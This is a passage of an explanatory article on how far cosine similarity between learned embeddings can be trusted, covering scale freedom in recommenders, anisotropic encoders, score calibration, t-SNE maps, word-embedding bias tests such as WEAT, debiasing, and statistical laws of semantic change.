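Two products with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, because their dot product is 0. A user with the vector (3, 2) has a predicted interest of 3 + 2 = 5 in the first product and 3 − 2 = 1 in the second. These predictions don't change if the second coordinate is divided by 10 for every product and multiplied by 10 for every user. The products become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the user becomes (3, 20), but the cosine between the products is now 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Rescaling the first coordinate in the same way instead gives a cosine of about −0.98. Judged by cosine, the products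 can therefore appear nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite while the recommender's predictions stay the same.

Steck and colleagues also considered the extreme case in which the vectors have as many dimensions as there are products. One permitted scaling then makes the cosine between any two different products exactly zero. Another makes the cosines between users match those computed from the raw table, so training has no effect on them.

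Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items to see what happens with shorter vectors. They assigned each item to one of five clusters, gave users different tastes for the clusters, and made some items much more popular than others. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of similarity in meaning, and in a simulation they could define similarity by the clusters. They then trained vectors of 50 numbers with the joint penalty and with the separate penalties, and plotted the cosines between all the items. Three reasonable scalings under the joint penalty produced very different plots, and the separate penalties produced yet another. They compared the plots by eye, so the simulation shows how much the cosines can vary but does not rank the methods.

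The separate penalties do give a unique answer. Suppose one latent dimension adds P to the penalty on users and Q to the penalty on products. Multiplying the user values by s and dividing the product values by s changes the total to s²P + Q/s², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Each dimension therefore has one best scale. The vectors can still rotate together, but this doesn't affect their cosines.

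This scaling gives unique similarities, but they may still be poor, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best. In earlier experiments, models trained with the joint penalty predicted users' held-out choices more accurately. An engineer who picks the model with the best predictions may therefore get the one with arbitrary cosine similarities.

The proof covers only linear models, but Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where different layers may have different penalties. For word2vec, the freedom follows directly from the objective, which contains the centre-word and context vectors only through their dot products. Stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other to compensate leaves the objective unchanged. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that an invertible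 linear change of coordinates preserves the information in the vectors but can change their cosines. In practice the training procedure settles on some scale, and word2vec's cosines have agreed fairly well with human ratings in experiments, though the training objective alone does not guarantee this.

### Ways to fix the scale

One remedy is to compare predictions instead of learned vectors. Two users can be compared by their rows in the table of predictions XABᵀ and, by the same logic, two products by their columns. Rescaling does not change this table, so these cosines are well defined. Steck and colleagues also suggest correcting for popularity before or during training, or training with the cosine itself.

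Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues for the last of these and attributes the problem to training with one measure and comparing with another. If training forces every product vector to have length 1, a rescaled solution is generally ruled out because its vectors no longer have that length. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training does not help, because the arbitrary scale has already changed their directions.

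Bouhsine's proof requires more variety among the items than Bouhsine states. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and cosine 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 moves them to (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which keeps their lengths at 1 but raises their cosine to 0.5. Ruling out every such rescaling takes at least as many items as dimensions, and the items' squared coordinates must differ enough from one another. A catalogue of thousands of products will normally meet both conditions.

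Bouhsine also says that the cosines of sentence encoders, which normalise their vectors during training, reflect genuine semantic relationships, but the proof does not establish this. Fixing the scale makes the cosine a definite property of the trained model, but testing whether it measures similarity in meaning requires human ratings or some other outside standard.

### What a high score between two words means

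Psychologists distinguish association, or relatedness, from similarity. *Coffee* and *cup* are associated because they often appear together, though they have little in common, while *cup* and *mug* are similar because they name nearly the same object. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) showed that WordSim-353, the most popular test of word similarity at the time, mixed the two. Its raters gave *coffee* and *cup* 6.8 out of 10, higher than *car* and *train*. The instructions also told raters to count opposites as similar.

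Hill and colleagues built a new test of 999 word pairs and paid 500 English speakers to rate how similar the words in each pair were. They explained similarity to the raters with examples: *cup* and *mug* are synonyms, *alligator* and *crocodile* are very similar, and *car* and *tyre* are related but not similar. The raters gave *student* and *pupil* 9.4 out of 10, and *smart* and *dumb* 0.6, although people readily associate the last two words. When another 100 people rated the pairs from the older WordSim test under the new instructions, the average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07.

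The word vectors of 2014 did poorly on the new test. Hill and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put the pairs in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The models scored between 0.10 and 0.41, while pairs of human raters averaged 0.67. All the neural models did worse on the 333 most strongly associated pairs, which suggests that they scored associated words as similar. A version of word2vec that uses grammatically linked words as context, instead of all the words within a window, distinguished similarity from association better. Narrowing the window made little difference for word2vec.

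A simple theory of text shows how the confusion arises. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) assumes that each document is a mixture of topics, each topic has its own word probabilities, and word order does not matter. Suppose *cup* is half as likely as *coffee* in every topic. An embedding that exactly reproduces the co-occurrence ratios then gives the two words identical vectors. In this theory, word2vec recovers the same geometry with some distortion. In practice, word2vec uses only the words in a small window, so it can also pick up grammatical differences that the theory leaves out.

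For some purposes, a researcher wants similarity scores to reflect shared topics. Freyaldenhoven had a language model write a 500-word economic profile of each of 363 US metropolitan areas, and then grouped the areas by the embeddings of these texts. The groups included declining industrial cities that now depend on universities and hospitals, and areas that depend on energy and resource extraction. Employment data provided an outside check on the similarities, and the embedding-based groups separated patterns of local employment more sharply than groups based on a chosen set of industry and population statistics.

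### Common words and dominant dimensions

Word frequency can distort a score too. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model that computes contextual embeddings. They used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". Experts had labelled each pair by whether the word has the same sense in both sentences. The researchers counted a pair as "same" if the cosine between the word's two embeddings was at least 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples. In the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, experts had labelled 54 percent of pairs "same", but only 25 percent met the cosine threshold.

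Frequent words tend to have more senses, but the effect remained after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of senses. They suspect it comes from how widely a word's vectors spread. They took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contained the ten vectors. The radius grew with the word's frequency, with a correlation of 0.62. If the vectors of a common word spread more widely, the similarity between two uses with the same sense is more likely to fall below a fixed threshold. A simple correction for frequency barely improved the predictions of human ratings, so the distortion is probably not a constant offset for common words.

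Many language models have the opposite problem and give unrelated texts high scores. Researchers call a space anisotropic when its vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, or lie in a narrow cone. A single large coordinate can make the cosine misleadingly high. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) match only in their first coordinate, but their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. In GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, one coordinate out of 768 accounts for 41 percent of the variance, and two random sentences have an average cosine of 0.996.

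*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares 19 measures of similarity on 19 encoders, the models that turn a text into a vector. On the ten encoders with well-spread vectors, the best alternative to the cosine improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001. On the other nine, the improvement was 0.055. The best alternative on those nine ranks each vector's coordinates from smallest to largest and compares the rankings, so a huge coordinate counts only as the highest rank.

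To test whether the dominant directions caused cosine to do worse than the other measures, Parupudi removed the ten strongest from each encoder. On the crowded encoders, the average correlation between cosine and human labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures' advantage shrank by 87 percent. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10 percent. On the well-spread encoders, removing the strongest directions made cosine slightly worse, because these directions carried useful information. The comparison with random directions is good evidence that the dominant directions caused the problem, though removing them also removes whatever else they encode.

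A model's training is only a rough guide to whether its embeddings are well spread or crowded. Most encoders trained to compare texts have well-spread embeddings, but E5-Mistral's are crowded despite such training, and multilingual BERT's are well spread without it. Measuring the share of variance in the largest coordinate is safer than relying on how the model was trained.

### Reading a score from a current encoder

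A well-spread space gives a better ordering of pairs, but the size of a score may still be hard to interpret. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six widely used encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. All six put the pairs in about the same order as the raters, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.86, but their cosine values differed greatly. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 (on a scale from 0 to 1) under one encoder and 0.19 under another. People had rated 24.5 percent of the pairs at 0.8 or above, but a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 percent under one encoder and 84.5 percent under another.

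Training choices contribute to this. The loss that trains the E5 encoder divides cosines by 0.01 before comparing them, which magnifies small differences, so the scores can stay bunched near the top. The version Tacheny tested gave 82.6 percent of the pairs a cosine of at least 0.8, yet its ordering was the best of the six. This fits Parupudi's finding that the share of variance in one coordinate predicted the cosine's failures better than the average cosine between random pairs did.

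Tacheny addresses this by fitting an increasing function for each encoder that converts its cosines to human ratings. Among pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8, the share that people also rated 0.8 or higher ranged from 29 to 73 percent across encoders before the conversion and from 79 to 86 percent after it. The scale still depends on the people who supplied the ratings, and the converted scores did not match human ratings on two datasets with different instructions. An increasing function also never reverses the order of two pairs, so it cannot correct an encoder that ranks *smart* and *dumb* above *student* and *pupil*.

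Physical measurements provide a test of similarity scores that does not depend on human opinion. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) gave 24 encoders phrases such as "2.5 meters" and "3 meters", and checked whether the cosines correctly ranked which lengths, weights, volumes and times were closer. The average encoder ordered 68 percent of the comparisons correctly and the best one 75 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Larger models did not do clearly better. In two of the most downloaded encoders, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters".

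The shared ".5" probably explains that error. For whole numbers, the scores followed character overlap more closely than difference in quantity. Opitz and Michail also tested whether the vectors contained the right distances but cosine similarity weighted the dimensions badly. They fitted new weights on some phrases and tested them on others, and average accuracy rose only from 66.9 to 68.4 percent. Bad weighting is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a more complicated formula might still recover the quantities.

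A low score does not show that two vectors contain different information either. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared several vectors for the same sentence in each of four models related to BERT. One was the average of the vectors for the sentence's words and word pieces, and another was the vector for a special marker at the start. In Electra, these two had a cosine close to zero, yet they did about equally well on 216 linguistic tasks. A program that had learned to recognise sentence structure from one kind of Electra vector could also do it from the other. In RoBERTa, the two vectors were very close but performed differently on the tasks.

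This is possible because a classifier can rely on a few combinations of coordinates and ignore the rest, whereas the cosine depends on all of them. But the experiment compares different ways of summarising one sentence. Tacheny's results are more relevant to comparing two sentences with the same encoder, which is its intended use. They show that the scores usually rank pairs well, but that interpreting their values requires a reference.

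### Neighbours that depend on the sample

Readers can easily read too much into lists of nearest neighbours when they use them to judge the people who wrote the texts. In a talk on their work, Antoniak and Mimno gave the neighbours of *marijuana* in three collections. These included *testing*, *addiction* and *steroid* in the *New York Times* sports section, *tobacco* and *caffeine* on a Reddit forum for science questions, and *cocaine*, *heroin* and *kilograms* in the opinions of a federal appeals court. A reader could easily conclude that Reddit users see marijuana as a mild drug and judges see it as a hard one.

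To find out how much of such a list is chance, they trained 50 models for every combination of six collections, four algorithms and three conditions. The conditions were keeping the documents fixed, shuffling their order, and drawing a new sample of documents with replacement. Shuffling added little to the variation that the algorithms produced on their own. Resampling added more, especially in small collections and in those with long documents. Resampling changed the neighbours of *pregnancy* in the opinions of another appeals court, which covers the US west coast.

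Antoniak and Mimno found that averaging over about 20 samples is enough, and that the spread across samples shows which differences are meaningful. If the cosine of *marijuana* with *heroin* varied by 0.05 from sample to sample, it would not be meaningful that it was 0.02 higher than the cosine with *tobacco*. The comparison between Reddit and the court could still be valid if the difference between the collections is larger than the variation within each.

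Resampling captures only one kind of uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) compares it with GloVe-V, a method that estimates standard errors from how closely the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence counts. A rare word that many documents use in the same way can look stable under resampling, even if its vector fits the counts badly. A word that is very common in only a few documents can look unstable even if its vector fits well, because many samples leave most of those documents out.

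### Splitting a score into parts

When two vectors are scaled to length 1, their cosine is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so one way to explain it is to look at each product. The original coordinates rarely have a recognisable meaning, so Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, first rotate the space. They use independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the words' values are as statistically independent as possible. Most words then have values near zero on most axes, and the words with the highest values on an axis suggest a name for it.

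The cosine similarity between *ultraviolet* and *light* is 0.485. The two words have values of 0.535 and 0.554 on an axis that Yamagiwa and colleagues call "spectrum". The product of these values, 0.296, is about 60 percent of the total. An axis for chemistry adds 0.030, and each of the other axes adds less. In a test that corrects for the number of axes (300), only the spectrum and chemistry contributions are too large to attribute to chance. *Light* also has a sizeable value on a boxing axis, presumably because of weight classes, but *ultraviolet* does not, so that axis contributes only 0.014.

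The breakdown depends on the choice of axes. Principal component analysis, which orders axes by how much the vectors vary along them, gives the same total of 0.485 but spreads it thinly over many axes with no obvious meaning. The correct total is therefore no evidence that the terms are the right ones. Repeating the analysis on other models provides better evidence. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA separately to a set of static word vectors and to four language models, and found over 100 axes with matching content in all five.

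Both analyses also begin by whitening the vectors, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Whitening undoes any arbitrary stretching of the dimensions, like that in the recommender system, and leaves only a rotation. But the score of 0.485 is then the cosine between the whitened vectors. A search engine that compares the original vectors would generally compute a different score, which these parts do not explain.

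When two sentences get a similarity score, people usually want to know which words produced it. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to find out. Some systems keep a vector for each word of a query, match it with the most similar word vector in the document, and add up the similarity scores. This shows which vectors matched, but each vector also contains information from the surrounding words. A match between the vectors for *bank* and *river* may therefore depend heavily on other words in the two texts.

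Attribution methods explain a similarity score in terms of the input words. They start from an uninformative text, move in small steps towards the real one, and add up how the score changes along the way. Because the score multiplies two vectors together, these methods have to credit pairs of words, one from each sentence, rather than single words. This produces a table with a number for every pair. In one version the numbers add up exactly to the score, but the encoder needs some retraining. For an unmodified encoder, the numbers are approximate.

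Another approach trains parts of the vector to measure chosen aspects of meaning. One such encoder gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity score of 0.76. The shared concepts raise the score, and the different numbers of singers lower it. This breakdown is easier to understand than a table of word pairs, but someone has to choose the aspects in advance.

All these methods explain the model's score. They can show that "2.5 meters" matched "7.5 meters" because of the shared ".5", which can help a user decide whether to trust the result, but they do not make the score a better measure of length.

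### Clusters on a two-dimensional map

A list of scores is hard to take in, so papers often show embeddings as a map. The usual method is t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. It turns the distances between the original vectors into weights. For point i, the weight of point j is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between them and σᵢ sets how far point i looks for neighbours. The program chooses σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, often to between 5 and 50. The program then averages the weights in the two directions and scales them so that all the weights p for the data add up to 1.

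Next it places the points on the map, usually at random, and computes a second set of weights q from the distances e on the map. These are proportional to 1/(1 + e²) and also add up to 1. The program moves the points step by step to reduce the sum, over all pairs, of

p × log(p/q)

A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so minimising the sum pulls close neighbours together. The q's must add up to 1, so placing two unrelated points close together leaves less weight for the real neighbours. This pushes unrelated points apart.

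The size of a cluster on the map means little because of how the program chooses σᵢ. Suppose the words for colours form a cluster ten times as tight as the words for food, with the same internal arrangement, and both clusters are far from everything else. For the colours, d is ten times smaller, but the program also makes σᵢ ten times smaller, so d/σᵢ is the same. The two clusters therefore have the same weights and come out at about the same size.

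The gaps between clusters are unreliable for a different reason. The expression above is 0.61 at a distance of one σᵢ, about 0.000004 at five, and about 2 × 10⁻²² at ten. Clusters five σᵢ apart already have almost no weight between them, so doubling the distance from five to ten σᵢ hardly changes the sum. The clusters' final positions relative to each other depend largely on the starting positions and on the other points in the way.

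A cluster on a t-SNE map may not exist in the original vectors. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) showed that random points with no structure can form convincing clumps when the perplexity is low. Rerunning t-SNE with different starting positions and perplexities will expose many of these false clusters. Comparing the distances within and between the groups in the original vectors is a more direct check. But for products from a recommender trained with the joint penalty, those distances depend on the same arbitrary scale as the cosines, and so does any map drawn from them.

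## Gender stereotypes and changing word meanings in dated text

Social scientists train embeddings on old books and newspapers to measure what a society associated with women, immigrants or particular jobs, and how those associations changed. This lets them study people who can no longer be given psychological tests, such as the Americans of 1910. A word's nearest neighbours are a poor basis for this because they vary with the sample of documents. The usual measures average over lists of words instead, and the better studies check the result against evidence from outside the text.

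### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a test from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. If someone is faster when male names and career words share a key, psychologists take this as a sign that the person associates the two. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosines instead of reaction times. It needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female first names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as words about careers and words about family. Each target word w gets an association score

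s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size is

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Suppose two male names score 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names score −0.02 and −0.06. The averages, 0.08 and −0.04, differ by 0.12. Dividing that by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.073, gives an effect size of about 1.6. If every score were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.6. It measures how well the scores separate the two lists relative to their spread, so tiny differences in cosine can produce a large value. Psychologists usually divide the difference by the spread within each group, which would give 4.2 here. WEAT divides by the spread of all the words, which includes the gap between the groups, so its effect size can never exceed 2.

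A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the result. It divides the target words into two lists in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original one. Four words can be divided into an X pair and a Y pair in six ways, and only the original division gives a difference of at least 0.12. The p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, so the effect size of 1.6 is very weak evidence. Two lists of eight words each allow 12,870 divisions, so a clean separation would rarely happen by chance.

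Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe vectors trained on web text. GloVe is related to word2vec but fits its vectors directly to co-occurrence counts. The vectors reproduced several biases that psychologists had found in people. Some were harmless, such as those about flowers and insects. Others concerned race and gender. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were, and male names were closer to career words than female names were. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that exposure to ordinary language might be enough to give people these biases. That explanation requires the associations to be present in text, and the test shows that they are, but it cannot show that people learned them there.

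*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) warns that an effect size may be an artefact of how the vectors are distributed, so it recommends the permutation test. However, that test reshuffles only the target words and keeps the attribute lists and the corpus fixed, so it does not show whether other career words or another sample of web pages would give the same result. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

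The researcher's choice of lists limits what the test can find. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who would not think to test for caste bias against certain Indian surnames. The paper's method generates the tests automatically from a list of names, and crowd workers found the resulting biases largely consistent with human stereotypes.

Despite these problems, researchers have used the test to compare societies. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* translated the English word lists and applied them to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 collections of web pages. It reports stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. This comparison depends on the translated words being equally common and having similar senses in each language, since differences in either could affect the cosines.

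A simpler approach is to count how often an occupation appears in the same sentence as a male or female word. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, did this alongside its embeddings. This method counts "he went to the doctor" as a sentence about a male doctor. Counts can also get the direction of an association wrong. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that *male nurse* is several times more common than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mostly when it is unexpected. Yet the vector for *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*, because it depends on all the contexts the words share. Embeddings can therefore avoid some of the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described.

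### Comparing occupations with the census

The strongest evidence that embeddings measure something about society comes from employment records. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, compared the gender associations of occupations with the share of women who held those jobs in the US census. They averaged the vectors of words such as *he* and *him* into one vector for men, did the same for women, and gave each occupation w the score

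bias(w) = ‖w − men‖ − ‖w − women‖

which is positive if the occupation is closer to the women's vector. They left out words such as *mailman*, which have a gender by definition.

In vectors trained on Google News, the share of women in an occupation in 2015 accounted for 46 percent of the variance in the bias scores. Occupations with about as many women as men had scores near zero. For earlier periods, Garg and colleagues used vectors that Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) had trained separately for each decade, on Google Books and a balanced corpus of American English. The relation between bias and employment was statistically significant in every decade from 1910 to 1990. Its scale also stayed roughly the same, which is necessary for comparing scores across decades. A score of −0.05 corresponded to a workforce of about 12 percent women in any decade.

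From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average bias moved towards zero while the share of women in these occupations rose. This agreement is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each decade, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will appear to match.

The bias scores follow stereotypes more closely than they follow employment. For a subset of occupations, Garg and colleagues used crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job is. These ratings accounted for 66 percent of the variance in the bias scores, compared with 41 percent for the census shares. When both went into the same regression, the ratings remained significant and the census shares did not. However, the raters were present-day Americans, and nobody collected such ratings in 1910, so the same comparison cannot be made for that period.

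Garg and colleagues then applied the method where they had little or no outside data. Adjectives about intelligence, such as *logical* and *thoughtful*, became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while adjectives about appearance showed no significant trend. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel* in 1910, and *inhibited*, *passive* and *sensitive* in 1990. The overall pattern of adjectives changed sharply for women between the 1960s and 1970s, which Garg and colleagues link to the women's movement, and for Asian Americans in the 1960s and 1980s, which they link to immigration. The change was gradual for Hispanic surnames, which makes it less likely that the corpus or the training produced the sharp breaks, since either would probably have affected all the groups.

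The only outside check on the adjective scores comes from two studies, in 1977 and 1990, in which people rated how strongly 230 adjectives suggest men or women. The scores for those decades agreed with the ratings. The results for 1910 depend on assuming that the method works for adjectives as it does for occupations, and that books reflected popular attitudes. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that books may not have reflected them. They could not study Black Americans because their procedure for choosing typical surnames gave almost the same list for Black and White Americans.

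Training for each decade started from the previous decade's vectors, which may partly explain why neighbouring decades resemble each other. Garg and colleagues repeated the analysis with vectors made by compressing each decade's PMI table separately, and the results were similar.

### Removing the gender direction

Engineers who build search engines or programs that screen job applications would prefer vectors without stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove them from the Google News vectors. They took ten pairs of words, such as *she* and *he* or *daughter* and *son*, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. A single direction accounted for most of the variance among the ten differences, far more than any single direction would for ten random vectors. They called it the gender direction, g.

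Occupations closer to *she* along the direction from *he* to *she* tended to be those that crowd workers considered stereotypically female, with a rank correlation of 0.51. Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for pairs of similar words whose difference points the same way as *she* − *he*. Most of ten raters judged 29 of the top 150 pairs to be stereotypes, such as *nurse* and *surgeon*, and 72 to be appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*. This search cannot return *doctor* for both genders, just as the analogy test cannot return an input word.

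The removal has two steps. For every word that is not gendered by definition, the program subtracts the part of its vector that lies along g and stretches the rest back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

If g is (1, 0), for example, a word at (0.6, 0.8) first becomes (0, 0.8) and then (0, 1). The program then adjusts pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that they differ only along g, by equal amounts in opposite directions. Since *babysit* now has no component along g, it is equally close to both.

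After the removal, the share of stereotyped pairs fell from 19 to 6 percent, and the answer to "*he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what?" changed from *nurse* to *physician*. Scores on standard tests of similarity and analogy changed by less than half a percentage point.

Gender can also affect the similarity between two neutral words. In the original vectors, *receptionist* was much closer to *softball* than to *football*, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67 percent of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball* to the gender direction. After they removed this direction, baseball jobs such as *infielder* moved up the list of occupations closest to *softball*. However, they had no independent measure of how much of this indirect bias remained.

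In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that most gender bias remained in word vectors altered to remove it. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words according to the original vectors, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A standard algorithm then sorted the altered vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5 percent accuracy, compared with 99.9 percent for the original vectors. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words also identified the original bias of 88.9 percent of 4,000 others, down from 98.3 percent before the alteration.

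*Nurse* was no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it was still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias by the share of male-biased and female-biased words among its neighbours. This measure's correlation with the original bias was 0.74 before the removal and still 0.69 afterwards.

Gonen and Goldberg obtained similar results for a method by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018), which trains new vectors from scratch and is designed to concentrate gender in one coordinate that can be dropped. After that coordinate was dropped, the clusters still matched the original bias with 85.6 percent accuracy. When Gonen and Goldberg ran WEAT on these vectors with first names and words about careers and family, the p-value was about 0.00008, or one in 12,870, the smallest value possible with two lists of eight words.

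Removing one direction changes so little because occupation words typically have only a small component along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the absolute cosine between an occupation and g averages 0.08, not much more than for a random direction. Removing a component of that size reduces a vector's squared length by 0.08², or 0.64 percent. If two such words have components of the same sign and a cosine of 0.40 with each other, the removal reduces that cosine to 0.396. The most stereotyped words have larger components along g, but most of their similarity to each other also comes from other directions.

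Some of what is left over may not be gender bias. The most female-biased words included *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *petite*, and the most male-biased included *rookie*, *training camp* and *journeyman*. An algorithm could separate many of these by topic, because the first group is about bodies and clothes and the second is about sport. Bolukbasi and colleagues make a similar point about *mathematician* and *geometry*, which are both strongly male-biased but are similar for a good reason. Someone who wants to prevent discrimination may not care about the distinction between topic and gender bias, because a program that ranks job applications could use sporting vocabulary to favour men even without access to the gender direction. But the distinction matters a good deal for understanding how an embedding represents gender. Erasing every topic that correlates with gender would remove much of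 the vocabulary's ordinary meaning.

In the attribute model of the king and queen analogy, gender affects co-occurrence independently of every other attribute, so it has its own direction. Real writers mention men and women in connection with different topics, so traces of gender are spread over many directions. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it. So if erasing a concept's direction from a model leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, that behaviour may still depend on the concept.

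A direction can also capture more than its name suggests. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review article, describes a study by Kurdi and colleagues that placed 20 social groups on a line from unfriendly to friendly and another from dumb to smart. The two sets of positions were positively correlated, as were people's implicit associations, although one theory of stereotypes predicted no correlation or a negative one. The review presents this as evidence that embeddings capture implicit cultural associations. But both lines run from a negative trait to a positive one, so a general tendency to write favorably or unfavorably about a group might be enough to produce the correlation.

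### Laws of semantic change and a shuffled corpus

Dated text can also show how word meanings changed. *Gay* once meant cheerful, and *broadcast* meant scattering seed. Hamilton and colleagues studied such changes in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, using six corpora in English, French, German and Chinese spanning up to two centuries.

Vectors from different decades are not directly comparable, because each model's space has an arbitrary rotation. Hamilton and colleagues therefore rotated one decade's vectors to bring them as close as possible to the next decade's, over the whole vocabulary. They then measured a word's change as 1 minus the cosine between its two aligned vectors. The method works if most words kept their meaning, since the alignment would remove a change that affected every word in the same way.

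They tested the approach on 28 shifts that historical linguists had already documented, such as *gay* moving away from *happy*. With word2vec vectors from all English-language Google Books, every shift went in the right direction and 89 percent were statistically significant. In the much smaller corpus of American English, 88 percent went in the right direction and only half were significant. They then listed the ten words whose vectors had changed most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven had really changed meaning, such as *wanting*, which had moved from "lacking" to "wishing". *Romance* was on the list only because some of the scanned books contained advertisements.

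From the full data Hamilton and colleagues proposed two laws. According to the law of conformity, common words change more slowly than rare ones. According to the law of innovation, words with more senses change faster than equally common words with fewer senses. They wrote the laws as a formula:

change ∝ (frequency)^β₁ × (number of senses)^β₂

Across the corpora, β₁ ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 and β₂ from 0.08 to 0.53. The researchers standardised the change scores before fitting the formula, so these values show the direction of each effect but can't be read directly as rates of change. They had no count of each word's senses, so they instead measured how rarely the words that appear near a given word also appear near each other. *Mail* and *letter* both occur near *postage* and near each other, so *postage* counts as having few senses. By this measure, *yet* and *even* had the most senses.

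Sampling error can imitate both laws. Take a word that occurs near m different context words, all equally often, and suppose its meaning never changes. If a program counts n of its co-occurrences in each of two decades, the two sets of counts will differ by chance, and the cosine distance between them will be about

(m − 1) / (n + m − 1)

With 100 context words, the distance is 0.165 for a word with 500 co-occurrences and 0.002 for one with 50,000, so the rarer word appears to have changed about eighty times as much. More varied contexts also increase the distance, which rises to 0.285 with 200 context words and 500 co-occurrences.

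Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested for this problem with a control experiment. They argued that a law of semantic change should appear in the real historical corpus and be absent, or at least weaker, in a matched corpus where no change can have happened. Shuffling texts among the decades produces such a corpus, because every "decade" then contains the same mixture of old and new writing. Any change the method still detects must come from the method or from chance.

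The law of conformity was largely an artefact of the word vectors. The law of innovation, which concerns the effect of multiple senses, was largely a by-product of frequency. This is plausible because frequency and the measure of senses were correlated at between 0.45 and 0.8 in Hamilton and colleagues' data, and the positive effect of senses emerged only after they corrected for frequency. A third proposed law, that typical members of a category change more slowly, survived in a much weaker form. Dubossarsky and colleagues also proved that vectors built from counts depend on word frequency in a way that makes it impossible to study frequency as a separate cause.

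Hamilton and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They chose word2vec to study the laws because they knew that sampling error makes common words look more stable in vectors built by compressing a PMI table. They argued that word2vec avoids the problem when training for each decade starts from the previous decade's vectors, and that it may have the opposite bias, since common words receive more updates. Their argument is reasonable but theoretical, and a shuffled corpus tests it directly. *Word Embeddings* (2020) later used a randomly composed corpus in the same way to re-examine the law of conformity with word2vec and two related methods.

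A comparison within a single period also raises doubts about the law of conformity. *Words are Malleable* (2017) compared the vocabulary of Labour and Conservative speakers in the British parliament while Margaret Thatcher was prime minister. Rare words differed more between the parties than common words did. The paper interprets this as the law of conformity extending to political viewpoints, but sampling error would produce the same pattern. The law of innovation held only weakly. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), a survey of the field, considered it an open question whether such laws exist.

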